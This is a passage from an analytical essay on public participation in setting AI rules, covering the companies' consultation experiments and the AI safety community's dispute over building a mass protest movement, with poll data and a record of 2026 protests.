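Meta has paid for larger public discussions. In October 2023 Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran a forum for the company with 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. They read briefing material, talked in small groups, put questions to experts, and answered the same survey before and after. They generally accepted chatbots that act like humans, as long as companies tell users they are talking to a machine. A second forum in 2024 brought in people from India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Türkiye.

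Discussion of this kind can correct misunderstandings that a quick vote would record as opinions, and Huang and colleagues regret that their participants could not deliberate. But the forum gave Meta advice on questions the company had chosen, and Meta does not appear to have linked any particular change in its chatbot to the results.

The Global Dialogues are repeated surveys that the Collective Intelligence Project started in 2024. In each round, around a thousand people from dozens of countries answer questions about their hopes and fears for AI and vote on one another's answers. No single company sets the questions, which makes it easier to ask about subjects a company would rather avoid, but companies don't have to respond to the results.

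### How much power the participants had

The table places each experiment on Arnstein's ladder, where consultation is the fourth of eight rungs and placation the fifth.

| Experiment | What participants could decide | Known change to a product | Activity since | Rung |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | Most of the rules for a test model | One principle in Claude 3 | Anthropic wrote its 2026 constitution itself | Placation |
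| OpenAI's grants | Grant winners designed methods; the public gave opinions | None directly | Led to the Collective Alignment team | Consultation |
| OpenAI's 2025 survey | Nothing; they ranked responses | A clearer rule on political content | OpenAI says it is still investing in this work | Consultation |
| DeepMind's focus groups | Nothing; their comments became rules in a study | None reported | A single study | Consultation |
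| Meta's forums | Nothing; they advised on set questions | None that Meta has identified | Repeated in 2024 | Consultation |
| Global Dialogues | Nothing; they gave opinions and voted on others' | None directly | Several rounds in 2024 and 2025 | Consultation |

Collective Constitutional AI is the hardest of these experiments to classify. Participants had more influence over the test model than consultation implies, because the researchers had committed to a scoring rule and used whatever passed it. But no customer used that model. Anthropic decided which principle to carry over into its products, and the participants had no way to object.

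Reviews of participatory AI suggest that this is typical. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado and colleagues, 2023) found that most projects consult people about limited design choices and few share control. *Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) contrasts this with Māori efforts to keep control of their own language data. In that case, a community could refuse a company access to data the company needed. The participants in the experiments above had nothing that a company needed.

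### Who picks the question

A company that runs its own consultation can choose a question whose answer will require it to change little. No one asked the participants whether Anthropic should build a more powerful model, how OpenAI should treat data workers, or how much risk of catastrophe is acceptable. Huang and colleagues concede that their method does not cover decisions about how a company is run, and warn that it could distract attention from those decisions.

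Rules set by the public may come too late to shape even a model's behaviour. Developers apply such rules during fine-tuning, a later stage of training. At the workshop described by the McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert pointed out how uncertain the effects of fine-tuning are. It may not remove biases that a model picked up from the text it learned from first.

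Companies accused of ignoring the answers can fairly reply that they are responsible for what their models do, and that a person ranking four responses cannot see some dangers. For example, a participant who likes a persuasive political message cannot see that someone might request a million of them. This justifies letting companies reject participants' choices, provided they explain why. OpenAI published its participants' answers, which lets outsiders challenge its decisions. It could also announce before a survey which results it would follow automatically. None of these experiments gives people a way to keep contesting a model's rules after they are in place. Participants at the Stanford workshop wondered how people might do this, as citizens do with a national constitution through court cases or civil disobedience.

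### A cross-section of the public and the people affected

Another problem is that a majority can outvote the people who would be harmed. *Envisioning Communities* (2021) gives the example of a town where most people may vote to build a factory beside a river, while those who live at the site would have to put up with the pollution. A perfectly representative sample would reproduce that result. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (Bao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about training models on average preferences, which can hide that a response acceptable to most people consistently fails a minority.

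One remedy is to recruit affected people directly, as DeepMind's researchers did. But twelve women cannot represent all women, and the researchers describe the four groups they recruited from as large and varied. For a general-purpose model, it is also hard to know whom to invite. *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* (Suresh et al., 2024) suggests concentrating participation on particular fields, such as health care or finance, where people can foresee the uses and harms, and sharing the results among everyone who builds products for that field. For example, tenants could help write rules for housing software that would apply no matter which company's model it used.

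A sensible process might use both kinds of participant. A cross-section of the public is well suited to deciding how polite or cautious a chatbot should be. For a rule about disability, the score could treat disabled participants as a separate group, so that the 30 wheelchair users in the earlier example could block the rule. Huang and colleagues chose not to analyse votes by demographic group, partly to protect privacy and partly to avoid claiming to speak for anyone. Those are good reasons, but without that breakdown the published analysis cannot show whether a particular group objected.

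### Unpaid work and publicity

Sloane and colleagues warn of "participation-washing" in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2022). They argue that people already do much unrecognised work for AI systems, and that a company can present this work, or a brief consultation, as evidence that it is acting fairly. *Envisioning Communities* recommends paying participants so that projects do not just extract their knowledge.

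Payment is easier to fix than publicity. Paying DeepMind's 44 participants $150 each cost $6,600, which is trivial for a large AI company, though the experts, moderators and researchers will have cost more. Publicity is harder to deal with because a company benefits from consulting the public, regardless of what it does with the answers. Anthropic told participants in its instructions that they would "play a part in the decision-making processes at a leading AI lab". It technically kept that promise by including one principle in a later model, but many participants probably expected more.

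Dismissing the experiments as advertising would be unfair, however, because Anthropic published its mistakes along with its results. A company interested only in good publicity would probably not have reported that its first attempts produced "annoying models" that apologised when a user said "hey". A better test is whether a company ever accepts a result that goes against its interests.

### Whether elected institutions should decide

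In *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2023), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich rejects the idea behind these experiments, that more people should be directly involved in more decisions about AI. He does not oppose democratic control of AI itself. He gives five reasons for his objection. Most decisions about AI do not need democratic approval to be legitimate. Wider participation duplicates the work of existing institutions. It uses up time and money, which can itself lead to injustice. Participants may overlook moral problems. Finally, wider participation is the wrong remedy for the injustices that lead people to call for it. He would prefer to improve the democratic quality of the agencies and officials who carry out collective decisions.

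The experiments give some support to his worry about oversights. Bergman and colleagues report that their focus groups never raised human rights such as privacy or political participation, though Claude's rules included them. Anthropic's participants endorsed a principle on human rights, but the researchers had supplied it as a starting example. A list of popular rules is a poor substitute for human rights, which exist partly to protect people whom a majority forgets. In *Examining Constitutional AI*, Skeadas, Levine and colleagues recommend that Claude's constitution refer to human rights law and the UN's principles for business, which would give Anthropic a standard that does not depend on who answers a survey.

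The objection that these experiments duplicate existing institutions is weaker. Those institutions leave many of the choices to companies. California's SB 53, for example, lets companies decide how much risk is acceptable. No legislature has decided how a chatbot should answer a question about a scholarship, and it would be strange for one to do so. A survey in 19 countries also gives a user in Kenya a little influence over an American company, which American elections do not.

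Participation and elected government can also work together. De Troya and colleagues cite Himmelreich in support of working through bodies that already act for affected people, such as the ombudsmen in their Dutch study. Taiwan provides another model, with what Small and colleagues consider the most consequential use of Polis so far. A government minister had asked for a platform where the whole country could discuss national issues, and people used Polis to deliberate on how to regulate Uber. Anthropic's experiment used much the same software, but in Taiwan the results went to a government that could make rules for companies. A public body could do the same with AI by asking people which harms testers should look for and then requiring companies to test for them.

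## The dispute within AI safety over building a mass movement

Like the companies in those experiments, the AI safety community has had to decide how much to involve the public, in this case in its own campaigns. For years it relied mainly on experts, jobs inside AI companies and private meetings with policymakers. Recently some of its members have tried to build a popular movement, which other members think will harm the cause.

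### Why the field worked in private

One reason, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, was that many people in the field thought publicity about superintelligent AI might make others hurry to build it. The worry had some basis, since Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which took the subject from internet forums to the bestseller lists in 2014, partly motivated the founding of OpenAI. People in the field also trusted long technical arguments more than newspaper coverage, and doubted that short versions of those arguments would do any good. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, told Transformer he was wary of taking existential risk to the "lowest common denominator" when people might lack the background to contribute.

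Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* credits private work with officials for President Biden's 2023 executive order, the UK's testing institute and some of the testing rules in the EU's AI Act. But policies that depend on a few sympathetic officials are easy to lose when those officials change. The Trump administration rescinded the order, and the EU later moved to weaken and delay its act.

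Some insiders had doubts before that. When McLean asked 17 safety experts in 2024 what mistakes the field had made, eight said it was too insular, and nine gave the most common complaint, that its arguments were too theoretical. Richard Ngo, formerly of OpenAI and DeepMind, said the field put so much effort into gaining money and influence that outsiders could not easily tell its stated motives from a desire for power.

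These interviews are weak evidence for public outreach, though campaigners cite them in its favour. The experts who called the field insular often meant that it was isolated from academics, social scientists and AI ethics researchers. Only three said the field had underestimated the public and policy, and three thought campaigning for a pause was a mistake. McLean's question was open-ended, so experts who did not mention outreach may still favour it.

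### The argument for a coalition

Alexander McCoy, a progressive organiser, led the left wing of Humans First, an advocacy group launched in March 2026. He told Transformer that Congress will deal with AI one way or another, and that the constituencies that organise will shape the law. Because safety researchers cannot match the industry's money, he wants them to join people who are already angry about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres. McCoy calls these grievances "symptoms" of a few unaccountable billionaires gathering enormous power, which he thinks is also what makes AI dangerous. He would put the people most affected at the centre of the movement because he says they will "fight the hardest".

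Others want a coalition for different reasons. John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network, worries mainly about extinction and describes other issues as "side roads to get to the destination". A resident who joins his coalition to stop a data centre may not share that concern. Akshyae Singh, who grew up in India and trains online video makers to talk about AI safety, doubts that people in the field can design a solution that benefits him without knowing how he feels. Both coalitions would need other people's support, but Singh's would also need their advice.

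The climate movement is the usual model for a mass movement on AI. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest, says the many climate groups, with their different tactics, work together because they agree on one goal, limiting global warming. She is unsure whether the groups worried about AI could agree on an equivalent goal. Screenwriters who strike over AI clauses and researchers who fear superintelligence do not yet share one.

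### Leicht's objections

Leicht set out the opposing case in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* in September 2025. He accepts that the public wants AI regulated. His first objection is that useful safety policy changes with the technology, while movements become attached to specific demands. By the time he wrote, a movement built around stopping at GPT-4 would have had an unworkable programme, and changing it could have felt like betrayal to its members.

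Nobody can observe a fall in the risk of extinction, whereas campaigners for road safety can move from seat belts to speed limits because road deaths show whether they are succeeding. Leicht therefore expects causes with clearer goals, such as the environment or opposition to big business, to take over the movement. Politicians could then satisfy it with laws that do little about catastrophic risk.

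He also thinks a failed movement would leave the field worse off. In his view, senators voted 99–1 against a moratorium on state AI laws because they believed the opposition was genuine. If they could trace constituents' calls to safety funders, they might dismiss even the calls nobody had organised. Experts would also get the blame for whatever the most extreme protesters did.

Leicht may overstate how hard it is for a movement to change its demands. He cites the Brexit campaign as a coalition that could not easily turn to another issue, but a reader replied on his site that the same coalition has since reassembled under the same leader, over migration and "control". On extreme protesters, Rogers cites Insulate Britain, whose roadblocks were unpopular but drew attention to home insulation and helped more moderate groups win policy changes. Leicht knows of such research, but says the effect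 depends on the public seeing moderates and radicals as separate, which shared funders would make difficult.

Leicht and McCoy both want safety advocates to work with people who have other worries about AI. They disagree about whether to unite those people in one movement, and Leicht does not want safety funders to create such a movement. He wants narrow groups that speak for a real constituency, such as young people, workers or artists, and he praises Encode, one of SB 1047's sponsors.

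### How the question changes the answer

Both sides appeal to public opinion, and polls can support either. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) found widespread worry about human survival, but *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (The Argument, 2026) found that few voters treat AI as a priority. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested which messages would move people to act, while YouGov asked about technology in general.

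| Question | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" | US adults, September 2026 (Quinnipiac) | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| How concerned are you that a technology will cause the end of the human race? | US adults, 2026 (YouGov) | 41% very or somewhat concerned |
| Which concerns you more, people using AI to harm humanity or AI agents doing so on their own? | US adults, September 2026 (Quinnipiac) | People 52%, AI agents 33% |
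| Is it likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI? | 3,008 registered US voters, May–June 2026 (The Argument) | 27% likely |
| Which two issues matter most to you? | The same voters | 6% named AI |
| Which of these messages is most compelling, and which least? | 1,063 Americans, October 2025 (Trippenbach and colleagues) | Existential risk came last of six themes |

The highest figure comes from the question that is easiest to agree with. A person can be "somewhat concerned" that AI "could potentially" threaten survival while thinking it very unlikely. YouGov also asked about concern and got a much lower figure, but its question was about whether technology in general will, rather than could, end the human race. The remaining figures come from questions about likelihood or questions that force a choice.

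The Argument also reports that 25% of voters thought extinction likely but did not count AI among their top two issues. That leaves about 2% who thought extinction likely and named AI, or roughly a third of the 6% who named AI. The percentages are rounded, but most voters who named AI probably did so for reasons other than extinction. This supports both McCoy's choice of issues and Leicht's fear that those issues would take over.

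In the message test, each person answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least compelling of four messages each time. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. This method only ranks messages against one another, so one of the six themes had to finish last even if people found them all alarming. Trippenbach and colleagues also report that around 60% of people say in various polls that they are concerned about losing control of AI, about the same as the shares in their own survey who worry about AI's effect on relationships (60%) and jobs (57%).

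Among people aged 18 to 24, existential risk came fourth of six. The test therefore also doesn't support the claim, made in the paper's abstract and repeated by Transformer, that every group puts existential risk last. In addition, the participants came from commercial online panels. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) used only surveys that recruited people at random, and excluded polls that let anyone sign up because they can be badly biased.

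A Quinnipiac University poll found that 86% of respondents would make AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Only 30% wanted to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% preferred to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans want to slow AI but not stop it. These results suggest a slowdown is more popular than a pause, though PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI, has called a pause "broadly popular".

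### Differences between groups

Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) reports a survey of more than 10,000 people, about 2,000 in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Seismic wants to mobilise the public on AI, so it has an interest in finding people ready to act. Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work for Seismic, write that women and people on lower incomes were substantially more worried about AI's negative effects than respondents overall. Poorer respondents were also more worried about jobs. According to Transformer's summary, women were more than twice as concerned as men.

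The people who work in AI safety are rather different from the people who worry most about AI. Transformer reports, without giving figures, that few women work in the field, particularly in technical jobs. It also lists content moderators in Nairobi and women humiliated by fake pornography among the people least represented in the field.

AI experts in general are more optimistic about AI than the public. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compared the two groups in the United States. According to *AI experts are optimistic, but Americans are wary, Pew survey shows* (2025), 56% of experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of adults. 15% of experts were more concerned than excited, compared with 51% of the public. Leaving decisions to AI experts would therefore not necessarily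 lead to more caution, though Pew's experts are a much broader group than safety researchers.

In June 2026, Pew asked 3,488 American adults whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned or more excited. Roser reports that 52% were more concerned and 9% more excited, a ratio of nearly six to one, up from about two to one in 2021. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, found that concern among young adults was still rising, along with worry about losing jobs.

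Comparing countries is harder because pollsters ask different questions. Trippenbach and colleagues cite a 2025 poll in which 71% of Americans feared that AI would put too many people out of work permanently, and a European poll in which over 60% of respondents viewed AI and robots at work positively. A person could hold both opinions. Stronger labour protection in Europe might explain some of the difference, as Trippenbach and colleagues suggest, but these two polls are not enough to establish that.

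American opinion may also be dividing by party, which PauseAI's US branch says it wants to avoid "at all costs". YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals between 2023 and September 2026, but went from 45% to 44% among conservatives. The gap is smaller on Pew's question, where 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited about AI. Protests may have contributed to the division, but so may President Trump's opposition to slowing AI down.

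People can support both protecting jobs and keeping AI under human control. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports an October poll in which people rated several priorities separately. About eight in ten said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers.

### Declarations and protests

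In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. Neither of the 2023 letters made public support a condition. Hinton and Bengio signed, as expected, but so did Steve Bannon, President Trump's former chief strategist, and Prince Harry.

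A similar mixture of people supported a 2026 declaration of policy priorities. The declaration's headings included "Keeping Humans In Charge" and "Accountability for AI companies", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. The supporters listed by Attack of the Fanboy include Bannon, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, the teachers' union president Randi Weingarten, and Meredith Whittaker, who had dismissed extinction risk as a "ghost story". Whittaker's support shows that people can share demands without agreeing about the size of the risk, although broad headings like these are easier to agree on than a bill.

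The first street protests were small. Michaël Trazzi, who spent a week on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London offices in 2025, organised one of the first protests of 2026 under the name Stop the AI Race. Transformer describes the crowd outside Anthropic's office as mostly men and nearly all white.

| Protest in 2026 | Main demand | Turnout |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the AI Race, San Francisco, March | AI companies should agree to pause if the others do | A few dozen to a couple of hundred |
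| Residents and Humans First, Kenilworth, New Jersey, July | Stop a data centre | More than 30 |
| Stop the AI Race, San Francisco, September | Stop the race to build more powerful AI | About two dozen |
| PauseAI, London, November | Pause the development of advanced AI | Hundreds, or around 1,000 |
| Extinction Rebellion and Pull The Plug, London, December | Regulate AI and halt the expansion of data centres | Hundreds |

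Torrez (2026) gives the September count in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*. For PauseAI's London march, Anadolu Agency's *Rreziku i zhdukjes njerëzore* reports hundreds of people, while Mills (2026) gives the higher figure in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*. McCoy had said that conversations about extinction among rich technology workers would not bring hundreds of people to a protest. The London march was largely about extinction risk and drew hundreds, possibly more than the environmental one two weeks later. But turnout also depends on the size of the place and how long people have to organise.

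On 10 April 2026, someone threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had reportedly posted in PauseAI's public chat group. PauseAI said it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence", and it bars its members from any illegal activity.

The broadest campaign so far was a national walkout on 20 October. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists 18 partners, including National Nurses United, the climate group Sunrise Movement, Women's March and Stop the AI Race. KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) reports that protesters outside OpenAI's headquarters also wanted Congress to write more thoughtful rules. The coalition kept its partners without dropping extinction, since the walkout's page quotes someone who puts the chance that AI kills everyone above 10%. This is evidence against Leicht's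 view, though partners usually have to make concessions when they negotiate a law rather than when they advertise a march.

### Humans First as a test

Humans First comes closest to the kind of movement Leicht warned about. According to Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*, two people from the Center for AI Safety incorporated it in January 2026, and the center lent it money. Coefficient Giving, Transformer's main funder, has also funded the center. Humans First began with a left and a right wing. In April it became a purely conservative group chaired by Amy Kremer, who had helped organise the rally before the Capitol riot of January 2021. McCoy helped turn the left wing into a separate organisation and then departed.

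Humans First turned its attention to data centres, and accelerationists called it a front for effective altruism. Leicht had predicted both the drift towards other issues and the accusation. But Kremer still lobbies Congress on AI safety more broadly. The accusation fits the Kenilworth protest poorly, because residents there had their own campaign and most of the protesters Transformer spoke to knew little about Humans First beyond its name. Humans First therefore can't assume that these protesters support the rest of its programme.

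Coalitions can also hurt people outside them. Spitfire News criticises a Humans First organiser for praising Senator Marsha Blackburn's plan for AI. Blackburn sponsors a child safety bill and had strongly implied that its purpose was to limit what children can read online about being transgender. Safety advocates who form such alliances may lose the trust of another affected group.

### Evidence that could settle the dispute

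Leicht's main prediction is that broad coalitions will drop the issue of catastrophic risk. Researchers could test this by following bills from first draft to final vote and comparing those backed by broad coalitions with those backed mainly by experts. The Sanders and Casar bill, which came from the labour left and would ban superintelligence, counts against the prediction so far, but it has not been through the bargaining needed to become law. Researchers could also ask people who joined over data centres or jobs whether, a year later, they support tests for loss of control.

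An experiment could test Leicht's claim about credibility. Researchers could show legislative staff identical letters from constituents and tell half of them that a safety funder had paid for the campaign. If those staff gave the letters much less weight, Leicht would have a strong case for keeping funders away. McCoy's claim that organised constituencies shape the law needs a different test, such as comparing the votes of legislators who have active local groups with those of similar colleagues who don't.

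Even if McCoy is right, the nurses and residents in a coalition might only make someone else's campaign bigger, because joining a march gives them no say over its demands. A group that wanted to share control could let its members vote on those demands, but its founders would have to accept that preventing extinction might not be the top priority.
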